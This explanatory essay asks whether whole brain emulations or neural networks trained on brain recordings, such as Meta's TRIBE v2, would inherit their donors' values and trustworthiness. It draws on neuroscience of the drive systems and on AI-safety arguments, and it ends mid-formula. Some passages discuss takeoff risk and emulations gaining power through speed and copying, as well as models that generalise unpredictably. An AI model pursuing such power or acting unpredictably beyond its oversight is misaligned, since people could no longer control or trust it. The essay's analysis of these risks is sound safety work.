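# Whether AI models trained on brain activity would inherit human motivations and trustworthiness

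## Brain emulation, recording-trained models and the question of inherited values

Whole brain emulation is a proposed computer simulation, built from the measured structure of a brain, that would work and behave as the original does. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Part of the appeal to people who worry about advanced AI is that a working copy of a person should keep that person's values, which engineers would otherwise have to instil in a machine some other way. An easier proposal is to record the activity of living brains and train an artificial neural network (a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) to predict the recordings. It is much less clear whether such a network would take on the motives or decency of the people recorded, because it would be trained to predict their brain activity rather than built from the structure of their brains.

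### Structure and activity

Brain emulation starts with a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome. To make one, a laboratory preserves a brain, images it finely enough to follow each neuron's branches, and traces which neurons connect to which. Researchers also measure how each type of cell behaves electrically and chemically, then build a simulation with a counterpart for every mapped cell. The donor is the person or animal whose brain researchers scan or record, and an emulation of a particular person has exactly one donor.

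Mapping the connections between neurons is slow and expensive. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* recounts a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain: $200–300 million for imaging, another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced connections, and up to 17 years of work. The essay suggests that the same map could now be made in about five years for $100 million, using a gel that swells the tissue, proteins that colour-code the neurons, and software that does the checking. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, over a thousand times as many as a mouse brain. *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (Muir, 2026) says only that human emulation might happen within our lifetime.

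A recording-trained model is a neural network trained to predict recorded brain activity. Typically, volunteers watch a film in a scanner, and the network receives the same film and predicts the recorded signal at each moment. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between its predictions and the recordings. This procedure doesn't require any part of the network to correspond to any part of a volunteer's brain. The network might therefore predict what a human brain would do while working internally in a non-human way, which would make it an alien predictor.

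### What the recordings measure

"Brain activity" covers several quite different signals, and a network can learn only from the ones somebody measured.

- Spikes are the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal to one another. A fine electrode next to a cell picks them up one by one, with excellent timing, but only from cells close to the electrode.
- Calcium imaging films neurons through a microscope. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires and makes an indicator molecule glow, so the film gives a slightly delayed and blurred view of spiking in thousands of cells. Researchers use it mostly in animals.
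- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygenation, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. It covers the whole brain at roughly millimetre scale, but the blood takes several seconds to respond.
- Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp, which arise when large populations of neurons are active together. Its timing is good to the millisecond and its sense of location is poor. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same currents.
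- Intracranial electrodes sit on or inside the brain, usually in patients who need surgery for epilepsy. They measure the summed voltage of the neurons around each contact, and sometimes single spikes, in whatever places the doctors had medical reason to reach.

All of these are partial readings of the brain's state. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, distinguishes between the stimulus at time t, i(t), the state of the brain, s(t), and the measurement, m(t), which reflects the state but is not identical to it.

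With those symbols one can write down the two main types of recording-trained model. An encoding model predicts the brain's response to a given stimulus:

predicted m(t) = f(i(t), i(t−1), …)

An autoregressive model predicts the next moment of activity from earlier moments, often with the stimulus as an extra input:

predicted m(t+1) = g(m(t), m(t−1), …)

An autoregressive model can continue simulating brain activity after the real data run out, because each prediction can be fed back in as input for the next. An encoding model cannot do this because it needs a stimulus for every response. People stay hungry or angry after a stimulus ends, so there is more reason to look for motives in autoregressive models, especially embodied digital twins, which are recording-trained models placed in a simulated body and environment where they can act.

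Encoding models are the more mature of the two. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, describes one that predicts how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to images. Models like this commonly have a shared "core", which turns the image into a set of features, and a separate "readout" for each neuron, which weights those features to predict its firing. Mineault and colleagues pooled results from ten studies to estimate how much recording it takes to explain 80 per cent of the variation in such responses that is not noise. They got about 3 hours for the primary visual cortex of macaques, 8 hours for that of mice, and 26 hours for V4, a later stage of macaque vision. These are best-case figures, since the test images were generally similar to the training images.

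### From a Reddit post to a Stanford consortium

The idea of reaching general AI by learning from brain data began informally. Gwern's *WBE and DRL* (2018), an essay by a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, credits a Reddit commentator, starspawn0, who had posted "A possible unexpected path to strong AI (AGI)" a year earlier. Gwern complained that people discussed only training a network from scratch or scanning a whole brain neuron by neuron, and overlooked the many options in between. The essay suggests that eye-tracking data could show a driving network which parts of a scene matter, and that EEG from listeners could serve as a second description of a piece of music. Brain activity could even supply the reward signal for things that people find hard to label, such as moral judgements and feelings of safety and fairness.

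The essay compares this to distillation, in which engineers train one network, the student, on the outputs or internal activity of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the brain, though the term can cover any system that a network, the student, learns to imitate. Gwern suggested taking many people's recordings in turn and nudging a single network towards each, so that it would learn the generic algorithm that all their brains run rather than copy anyone in particular. Gwern thought this could well produce general AI long before emulation did, but conceded that the early experiments probably did not beat ordinary methods. The proposal complicates the question of inherited values, because a student with hundreds of teachers has no single donor whose character it could keep.

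Six years later, Mineault and colleagues covered the same subject with safety as their stated aim. They distinguish sensory digital twins (models that map stimuli to neural responses), embodied digital twins, and biophysically detailed models, which simulate the brain from the bottom up and come closest to emulation. They treat fine-tuning on brain data as a separate proposal. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data or a new reward, so a language model, for example, would keep most of what it had learnt from text.

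In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, the most prominent recording-trained model so far. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls it a "digital twin of human neural activity", which is a loose use of the term. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a digital twin brain as a model of one specific person's brain that its makers keep updating with new measurements.

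*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, an encoding model that predicts fMRI signals from media such as film clips and podcasts. Three existing AI models process the words, sound and pictures separately. These models stay frozen, so the brain data never change them. Their internal activity, sampled twice a second, passes to a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), which the team trained and which takes in 100 seconds at a time. A last layer, specific to each participant, turns the result into one predicted fMRI value per second for each of 20,484 points on the cortex. The team also predicts signals in eight deeper regions. Training minimizes the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured signals.

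Meta reports over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, but the main training used only 451.6 hours from 25 of them. Well over half of those hours came from four people who watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends* and some films. Meta used the other 666.1 hours, from 695 people, to test whether the model generalises, which it does rather well by the standards of the field. On the cleanest dataset, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation for the median participant's own scan. Accuracy was still rising with more data, though it was two to three times lower in the deeper brain regions than in the cortex.

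Two features of this design bear on inheritance. First, the model treats the brain as a "passive observer" and does not yet capture an agent that produces behaviour, which D'Ascoli and colleagues describe as a fundamental limitation. Second, much of the information TRIBE v2 uses about a scene comes from frozen models that were trained on text, sound and video, without brain data. Anyone who found something like human values in TRIBE v2 would therefore still have to work out where they came from.

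A Stanford team is planning a larger project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on 2 November that the privately funded team intends to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or some 140 hours each. The team will combine high-field fMRI, which is good at showing where brain activity occurs, with a wearable form of MEG, which is good at showing when. On 11 November, it was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit participants, according to *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026).

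Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments, all feeding one predictive model, which the team will check against conditions held back from training. In the first round, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced, so the data will include some behaviour as well as passive viewing and listening. The team hopes that a model that must match both kinds of scan and the behaviour will resolve brain activity more finely than either scanner can, rivalling electrodes inside the skull. It calls this a hypothesis and has no data yet to test it.

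Others are also investing in the area. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) puts the investment at tens of millions of dollars and lists Neuralink among the builders, and Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) announces a separate fMRI collaboration between three universities. Meta and Stanford justify their projects mostly by their potential benefits to neuroscience and medicine. The hope about values comes from others, including the Asimov Press essayist, who originally took up brain emulation in the belief that imparting human thought and behaviour to AI models might align them with human values, but is now less certain of it.

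### Three things a model might do with a value

Saying that a model "has human values" can mean that it represents those values, acts in line with them, or is motivated by them.

A model represents a value when it contains enough information about that value to predict or describe how people who hold it respond. If such a model is shown a film of a stranger pocketing a wallet, it predicts the brain activity that accompanies a viewer's disapproval. TRIBE v2 can do something similar. D'Ascoli and colleagues gave it sentences about emotional pain and about physical pain, and it correctly predicted two regions where real volunteers' brains respond differently to the two kinds of sentence. It does not follow that the model minds anyone's pain, just as a pickpocket can know how people feel about losing their wallets without caring.

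Whether a system acts in line with a value depends only on its behaviour. A delivery robot that hands in every wallet it finds acts in line with honesty, whether it copies people who handed wallets in, gets a reward for each one, or responds to a camera overhead. TRIBE v2 cannot act in line with a value or against one, because it only outputs estimates of blood oxygenation.

Being moved by a value means having a motivation, an internal state that selects actions and adjusts them when outcomes or needs change. A description of such a state does not count. Someone who finds a wallet and cares about its owner will look for the new address if the one on the driving licence is out of date. She hurries if there is a prescription in the wallet, and she stops searching when the owner comes back. A robot without this motivation may keep leaving wallets at a lost-property desk that closed last month.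 In humans and other animals, much of this flexibility depends on the drive systems, which set needs, rewards, arousal and much of social feeling. These systems comprise the hypothalamus, brainstem nuclei and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond and learn. To have a motivation in this sense, a machine needs some internal state that does the same job, but it does not need these organs or the ability to feel.

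An honest person can also fail to act on their motives, for example by putting a lost wallet in a coat pocket and forgetting to return it.

Trustworthiness is a further property. It means acting as a decent, well-understood person would, including when unobserved, powerful or in a new situation. A trustworthy finder returns a wallet from an empty street, and would also return it if he ran the lost-property office and answered to nobody, or if the "wallet" were a password to a stranger's savings. Human motives do not guarantee this. A man who returns his neighbour's wallet but keeps a foreigner's is moved by loyalty, which is as human a value as honesty, and Mineault and colleagues warn that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce such partiality along with our virtues. The finder must also be well understood, because even if he is decent, an owner who knows nothing about him has no good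 reason to leave the wallet in his care.

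## The safety case for emulation and what it assumes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered three reasons why brain emulation might be a safer route to human-level machine intelligence than other kinds of AI: we would understand emulations, they would inherit human values, and they would change the world more gradually. Mineault and colleagues restate all three and say it is easy to find flaws in each. Bostrom also had doubts. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of his chapter, calls the reasons "putative benefits" and lists objections to each.

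### Bostrom's three reasons

People spend their lives learning to work out what others want and to notice when something is wrong with them. If an emulation worked like a person, we could use the same skills on it, and it could use them on us. But we have only practised on people who think at human speed and have unedited brains. An emulation that did a year's thinking in an afternoon would be hard to follow, and we know much less about how one would behave after engineers had modified it. Engineers could also design another kind of AI to be easy to understand, whereas an emulation has to copy the brain's existing design.

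The argument about gradual change concerns "takeoff", the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Emulation would require huge investments in scanning equipment, so outsiders could probably see it coming and prepare. Emulations might also be no cleverer than people, only faster and more numerous. But crude early emulations could help build better ones, which would speed up the takeoff. A slow takeoff would also make it more likely that several rival powers emerge, which Bostrom counts as a drawback. Other kinds of AI might still arrive later, and the world would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman,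 likewise describes emulation as an unstable stage that may still help people build safe AI.

The remaining reason to think emulation would be safe is that an emulation would have human values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of thirty researchers, describes emulation as software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) accepted that a sufficiently accurate emulation could keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but he expected the technology to produce a "distorted human-ish mind" first. He thought the research would probably produce neuromorphic AI even earlier, which borrows elements from the brain without being biologically realistic. Bostrom considered this less desirable than AI built from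 mathematical first principles, because programmers could build neuromorphic AI without really understanding it, like a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. A model trained on brain recordings is closer to neuromorphic AI than to emulation.

### The inheritance argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the argument that an emulation would inherit its donor's values runs roughly as follows:

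1. The causal organisation of the donor's brain (which parts affect which others, and how) fixes the donor's motivations.
2. The emulation reproduces that organisation.
3. The emulation therefore has the donor's dispositions, including in situations that nobody has observed.
4. The donor is trustworthy enough.
5. The emulation is therefore trustworthy enough.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its claim that an emulation would act as the donor would, even in situations where nobody has observed the donor. Suppose the donor is a bookkeeper who has never been offered a bribe. Her reaction to one would still depend on how her brain works, so an emulation with the same organisation should react in the same way.

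*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is an online dialogue about a plan by David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, to produce human emulations before 2040. One participant remarks that data on the physical causes of brain activity would let researchers predict that activity by deduction rather than induction. Similarly, an engineer with a calculator's full circuit diagram can work out its answer to a sum that nobody has typed in, while someone with only a list of past sums and answers has to extrapolate.

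Even a perfect copy would share the donor's dispositions only at the moment of copying. After that, the two would have different experiences, and Mineault and colleagues point out that even identical twins can lead very different lives.

### How much of the brain an emulation must copy

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) doubts that an emulation built from a connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, would have motivations at all. He assumes for the sake of argument that the mind is entirely physical, and asks which physical properties matter. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, which can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can make a person calm or excited, probably without altering the wiring, so two people with identical connectomes could be in quite different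 states of mind.

Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond. One is to say that the mind depends on the brain's organisation at a finer level than neurons, perhaps its chemistry. Emulation would then still be possible in principle but much less attractive, because engineers hoped to copy a brain without understanding all of it or recording every molecule. The other response is to adopt a biological theory of consciousness, which holds that experience depends on our particular biological machinery, so a computer simulation would lack it.

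Mandelbaum thinks the biological theory could be true, though he does not claim that it is. If it is true, and if wanting something involves feeling a certain way, an emulation would have no desires. It might not have beliefs either, since many theories hold that a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Emulations would then be "giant calculators" that we could neither control nor understand.

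Mandelbaum's point about chemistry is a strong objection to copying the wiring alone, but many advocates of emulation already ask for more than that. Asimov Press's list of the minimum components of an emulation includes hormones and other modulatory systems, certain non-neuronal cells, and the changes that activity makes to the wiring. In the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan, one participant gives about a 70 per cent chance that proteins in the neurons' membranes will be an obstacle, because a scan would have to measure the density of many different kinds. The objection therefore shows that emulation is harder to achieve, but not that a complete emulation would lack motives.

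His argument about feeling is less persuasive when applied to safety. If an emulation reproduced all the causes of the bookkeeper's behaviour, it would work as she does, whether or not it felt anything. If it sat idle, that would be evidence that its makers had left out some of those causes.

Existing simulations are far from reproducing the organisation of a human brain. According to Asimov Press, researchers at Fudan University simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains in 2024. They had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. Even a complete wiring diagram may explain less than expected. Barry Bentley told the Foresight workshop that in *C. elegans*, a synapse connects only about 1 per cent of the neuron pairs whose activity is correlated.

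*Superintelligence 27* notes that an emulation might need to be more faithful to inherit human values than to do useful work. An emulation of a bookkeeper could keep accounts as well as she does but lack her reluctance to cheat, and a company that only wanted the accounts done would have little commercial reason to improve it.

### Whether the donor is safe enough

Mineault and colleagues devote part of their roadmap to the question "Are Humans Safe?" People wage war, often fail to cooperate with outsiders, and use mental shortcuts that make them easy to manipulate. An accurate emulation would inherit these faults, along with any aggression or desire for power. Choosing an exemplary donor (they suggest Gandhi) would raise difficult questions about identity and values. They would rather copy selected abilities, such as robust perception and cooperation, than a whole person. This may well be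 wiser, but it gives up the inheritance argument. Developers would need to know which parts of the brain make the donor decent, which they wouldn't if they copied all of it.

It is also far from certain that anyone would choose donors for their character. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a society of emulations, predicted at the Foresight workshop that most emulations would be copies of the most productive people.

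Even a decent donor has only shown how they behave as one person, at normal speed, among other people who could stop them. An emulation could run much faster and in thousands of copies, which would give it power the donor never had. A bookkeeper's honesty at work, for example, is only weak evidence of what she would do with that power.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, relate the danger mainly to the circumstances in which emulations arrive. The donor's character does not settle the questions they raise about timing, security and publication. They think achieving emulation sooner would be safer, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also help, because there would be more emulations at the start. Computer security matters a great deal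 in their analysis. If attackers can easily steal computing time, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. Publishing the technology openly looks safer if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, and possibly more dangerous if they cannot.

Mineault and colleagues reply to such worries that emulations need only be safer than the other routes to general AI. This standard seems reasonable, because we have long experience with flawed people and none with a powerful machine whose goals we don't understand. But the comparison only helps if emulation arrives in time. Foresight Institute makes its strategy conditional on advanced AI not arriving very soon, and on a concerted effort being able to speed up emulation significantly without creating other risks. Mineault and colleagues estimate that mapping a human brain with electron microscopes would cost $20–59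 trillion, though they think newer optical methods might bring this below $1 billion within ten years.

Timing also seems to explain why the Asimov Press essayist lost some confidence in brain emulation as a way to align AI. The essayist, who published in January 2026 after a year of research and a 175-page report, cites only the speed of AI development and mentions no new finding about whether values transfer. The essay is therefore better evidence that emulation may come too late than that an emulation would lack the donor's values.

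### Replacing the structure with recordings

At the Foresight workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would have to cost no more than other advanced AI to be economically viable. A model trained on brain recordings is an attractive substitute because it would avoid most of the expense, which comes from mapping the brain. But it changes the argument about values, because the model reproduces, at best, the donor's recorded brain activity rather than the brain's causal organisation.

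With that change, the conclusion about unobserved situations no longer follows. It may still be true that the organisation of the bookkeeper's brain fixes her motivations, but this tells us nothing about a network that has a different organisation and merely matches her recordings. The argument needs a new premise:

*A network that reproduces the donor's recorded activity would also respond as the donor would in situations that nobody recorded.*

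Brain recordings alone cannot establish that a network trained on them will respond as the person would to new inputs. Two networks can both predict the recorded activity perfectly and still give different answers for inputs outside the recordings. For example, if the recordings were made while a bookkeeper watched films in a scanner, both networks will predict her responses to those films. But they may disagree about how she would respond to a bribe, in which case at most one is right. Something other than the recordings, such as the network's design or training, has to favour the correct prediction.

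Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem in the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan. The host had asked whether one could "just" train a giant transformer to predict neural activity instead of the next word, and whether this would better preserve the alignment advantage. Thiergart thought the advantage would disappear, or at least become harder to justify, because the system would no longer share the brain's structure. With a faithful emulation, we could rely on our knowledge of that structure and on our experience of the many living people who share it.

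She thought the idea might be technically feasible with models the size of GPT-4 or its successor, if researchers could get enough good recordings. She worried that the result would be powerful but not necessarily aligned. Training might produce an alien predictor that behaves unpredictably in situations it has not seen. This could happen simply because of the network's training and data, without any intent to deceive.

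The participant who had made the point about deduction largely agreed. This participant thought brain activity is slightly better training material than words, because it carries more information about the processes that produce the words, but still saw a serious risk that the network would generalise wrongly. Another participant contrasted human-like systems with "humanish" ones, which look and behave similarly but work differently. This participant thought emulation's structural constraints were a good reason to expect a human-like system. A network trained only on recordings lacks those constraints, unless predicting a brain well enough forces it to copy how the brain works.

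Bostrom's other two reasons are also weaker for a model trained on brain recordings. If the model is an alien predictor, our experience of people is a poor guide to it, and its human-like output could make us overconfident. We would also have less warning, because its makers could use much the same tools as the makers of language models, without first building an enormous scanning programme.

Mineault and colleagues suppose that only a small proportion of the systems that could behave intelligently would be safe for humans to live with. Training a model on brain activity as well as behaviour, and giving it a body, might rule out many of the unsafe ones. They also mention adding a connectome as a further constraint, which would bring the model closer to emulation. They leave open whether any of this would work, and they warn that datasets rarely cover every situation, which is why self-driving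 cars have failed in rare but critical situations. Brain recordings are also likely to miss the situations that matter most for trustworthiness. For example, recording someone's brain while she watches a film about a dictator would not show what she would do with a dictator's power.

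## The drive systems that recordings leave out

Most human brain recordings come from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The drive systems lie much deeper. They include the hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure near the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord and contains many small clusters of neurons called nuclei. If a donor's hunger, anger and concern for others depend on these regions, a model trained on her cortex might predict what she sees and understands but miss much of what motivates her.

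### How a need changes behaviour

Hunger is a fairly well understood example. When someone has not eaten for several hours, her stomach releases more of the hormone ghrelin and her fat tissue releases less of the hormone leptin. The blood carries both to the hypothalamus, where certain neurons start firing faster. These neurons connect to other parts of the hypothalamus, to the brainstem and, partly through intermediate regions, to the cortex. If she then walks past a bakery, her brain responds more strongly to the bread than it would after lunch.

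Small nuclei in the brainstem produce most of the brain's noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine, and their fibres reach nearly every region. These chemicals, called neuromodulators, carry little detail about the world, but they alter how circuits respond, so the same sight can prompt a person to act at one time and leave her indifferent at another.

Dopamine also helps to train later behaviour. An essay in the magazine Asterisk notes that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel the reward-prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In its simplest form, the learning rule is:

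δ = r − V

new V = V + αδ

Here r is the reward, V is the expected reward, δ is the error, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The need affects r, because food is worth more to a hungry person. Suppose she expects a pastry to be worth 4, and α is 0.1. If she is hungry and the pastry turns out to be worth 10, the error is +6 and her expectation rises to 4.6, which makes her more likely to go back. If she has just had lunch and the same pastry is worth only 1, the error is −3 and her expectation falls to 3.7, which makes her less likely to go back.

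Social cues can set off a similar sequence. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, detects faces, movement and threats without having to learn what they are, and can do so before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Asterisk also describes how Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard traced something like loneliness in mice to particular neurons in the hypothalamus. Isolation produces an unpleasant state that makes the mice seek company, and they interact more once reunited.

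### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has built a theory of the whole brain around this kind of training. As Asterisk explains it, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex (most of the cortex), the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep region that helps select actions. It can do little that is useful at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, with contributions from regions such as the pallidum, which lies next to the striatum. Genes fix most of its rules, and it produces innate reflexes and the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. On this view, the cortices of squirrels and people learn in much the same way, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each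 other because their steering subsystems reward different things.

It is less obvious how fixed rules could produce adult values. A man may be ashamed of keeping a lost wallet, but no innate circuit in his hypothalamus could contain the concept of a wallet. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, link learned concepts to innate reactions. Each takes input from many concepts and predicts one signal of the steering subsystem, such as one that leads to crying or goosebumps. Connections from concepts that improve the prediction survive, and the rest weaken. A boy whose parents scold him for pocketing a classmate's toy might therefore feel ashamed, years later, at the thought of keeping a lost wallet. Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, mostly in and around the striatum.

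If he is right, a person's values depend on learned links between concepts and drives. Recordings of the cortex might capture the concept of a wallet and some of its association with shame, but they would not capture the circuits that make shame unpleasant or that could attach shame to something new.

The Asterisk essayist finds the theory persuasive but calls it "far from validated in its details". Some evidence fits it well. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where most of the innate complexity should be if the theory is right. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where they form associations. This suggests that even a very small brain uses many training signals instead of one general measure of reward.

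Other evidence suggests that the division is too sharp. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons fire according to how closely each note matches a tutor's song the bird has memorised, so the reward depends on something learned. The hypothalamus also changes with experience. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) point out in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* that certain neurons there distinguish male from female mice more sharply after social experience. When a mouse wins several fights, lasting changes in these neurons make it more aggressive.

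If everyone had the same steering subsystem, researchers copying individual people could work it out once and reuse it for every donor. But if experience shapes it, part of each donor's character is stored in regions that recordings seldom reach.

### Where the recordings come from

Meta's TRIBE v2 covers the cortex and eight deeper regions, which d'Ascoli and colleagues list as the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus, caudate, putamen, pallidum, accumbens and lateral ventricles (fluid-filled cavities). The list does not include the hypothalamus or brainstem. The caudate, putamen and accumbens make up the striatum, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. Of the eight regions, he includes only the pallidum in his steering subsystem.

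Researchers have good practical reasons for leaving out the brainstem. Many of its nuclei are only a few millimetres across, so one fMRI measurement can mix the activity of neighbours that do different things. Large arteries and pulsing fluid surround it, and it shifts slightly with every heartbeat, which adds noise. The scanner's receiving coils fit around the head, so they pick up the weakest signal from the middle, where the brainstem lies. Stronger scanners and corrections for heartbeat and breathing help, but researchers have to plan the scan around them.

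Other methods have similar gaps. EEG and MEG register little from deep structures, because the signals weaken with distance. Surgeons place intracranial electrodes where they suspect seizures begin, often in the temporal or frontal lobes and sometimes in the hippocampus or amygdala. They seldom have a reason to enter the hypothalamus or brainstem, where bleeding would be very dangerous. Patients with Parkinson's disease sometimes receive electrodes in deep regions involved in movement, and some of these devices also record. But the disease and its treatment both alter dopamine, so these recordings are a poor guide to ordinary motivation.

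### How far motivation depends on these regions

The study by Nair and colleagues shows what a drive can look like in neurons. Earlier experiments had established that stimulating certain neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus makes a male mouse attack and silencing them stops it from fighting. Yet very few of these neurons fire specifically during attacks, so the team analyzed their activity as a group, using calcium imaging from six male mice as they met other mice in their cages.

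They fitted a mathematical model that reduced this activity to seven or eight variables and described how each one changed over time. The model received no labels for the animals' behaviour. In every mouse, one variable faded much more slowly than the rest, taking more than 50 seconds (its time constant) to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value once the input stopped. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a mild form of aggression) and 0.82 during attacks. A single attack lasted about 5 seconds, but the pattern of activity in which attacks were likely lasted about 80 seconds.

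The variable therefore seems to track how aggressive the mouse is, as well as what it is doing at that moment. Across 14 mice, differences in the time constant accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in time spent attacking (r² = 0.77). The correlation is strong, but the sample is small and the result does not show that the slow activity causes the aggression. Nair and colleagues say that a definitive test would have to disturb the neurons directly.

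Calcium activity in the hypothalamus might simply follow a slow signal from elsewhere in the brain, and fitting a model to recordings cannot rule that out. To test this, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, used light to activate chosen neurons in mice. The technique requires the mouse's head to be fixed in place, so it cannot fight, but watching other mice fight produces much the same state. After the fighting mice had gone, the researchers stimulated five neurons at a time in two-second pulses, 20 seconds apart. When the neurons were ones that contribute to the slow variable, activity built up from one pulse to the next and levelled off after the third, whereas activity soon fell back when they were linked to a faster variable.

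This is good evidence that the hypothalamus can sustain the state by itself, but weaker evidence about behaviour, because the stimulation didn't obviously change what the immobilised mice did. The behavioural effect is clearer in free-moving animals. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a review article, reports that activity in the region can stay high for minutes after an intruder has gone, and that a mouse that meets a second intruder soon after the first is more likely to attack and attacks sooner. A model that predicted the mouse's response from the second intruder alone would miss the effect of the first.

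Some of the best evidence in people comes from the side effects of medicines. Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that make dopamine. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take agonists develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, sexual behavior or binge eating.

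Most early reports described single cases or small groups. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* summarises a much larger 2010 survey by Weintraub and colleagues, who interviewed 3,090 randomly selected patients from clinics in the United States and Canada about the four behaviours. The survey, which a drug manufacturer supported, linked the disorders to agonists. A smaller study in Luxembourg, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020), also found a link, with signs of a disorder in 15.4 per cent of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9 per cent of 217 patients not taking them.

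These studies were not randomized, so patients who received agonists may have differed from the others beforehand. But *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) makes a causal link more likely. It followed patients over time and found that the disorders affected almost half of them after five years. The average dose of agonist and length of treatment were associated with the disorders, while levodopa was not. The risk remained high in patients who cut their dose by more than half, but in those who stopped taking agonists it was no longer significantly higher than in people who had never taken them.

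A patient in this position may know exactly how his gambling is hurting his family. His knowledge and memories can stay much the same while a drug changes how strongly he wants to bet. A model trained on recordings of his brain from before the treatment would have had no data from which to predict how he would behave on the drug.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual neurons in the head of the roundworm *C. elegans* and measured the response of the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). Signals spread differently than models based on the worm's anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, the junctions that a connectome records. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* is a draft map of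 one such "wireless" system, which uses small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that researchers have hardly studied.

This finding is a bigger problem for copying a brain from its wiring than for training a model on its activity, because a recording captures the effects of wireless signals on the neurons it covers. But the recording does not show which chemical carried a signal, and human recordings cover a far smaller share of the brain than these experiments covered in the worm's head.

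### Whether a model could infer an unrecorded drive

Recordings of the cortex could still carry information about these drives, because the hypothalamus can affect complex behaviour only by affecting other parts of the brain, including the cortex. If hunger changes how a woman's cortex responds to bread, her cortical activity contains information about her hunger. A model that predicted this activity very accurately would have to use that information, and might represent her hunger without any data from the hypothalamus. Scientists often infer things they cannot measure directly from their effects. Nair and colleagues similarly inferred a slow variable from the activity of many neurons, although they recorded from the hypothalamus itself.

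The reply is plausible for an autoregressive model, which could use earlier brain activity to estimate a hidden state. It fails for an encoding model such as TRIBE v2, whose only inputs are the film or sound and the identity of the participant. If a participant watches the same clip twice, once hungry and once full, TRIBE v2 has to predict the same response both times. Its predictions can reflect a drive only when the stimulus arouses that drive, as a frightening scene arouses fear.

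For any model, the recordings also have to contain enough variation in the drive. Suppose the response of some patch of cortex to pictures of food, y, depends on hunger, h:

y = a + bh + noise

The slope b is the effect of hunger on the response. The standard error of the estimated slope, which measures its uncertainty, is approximately:

SE(b) = σ / (√n × sd(h))

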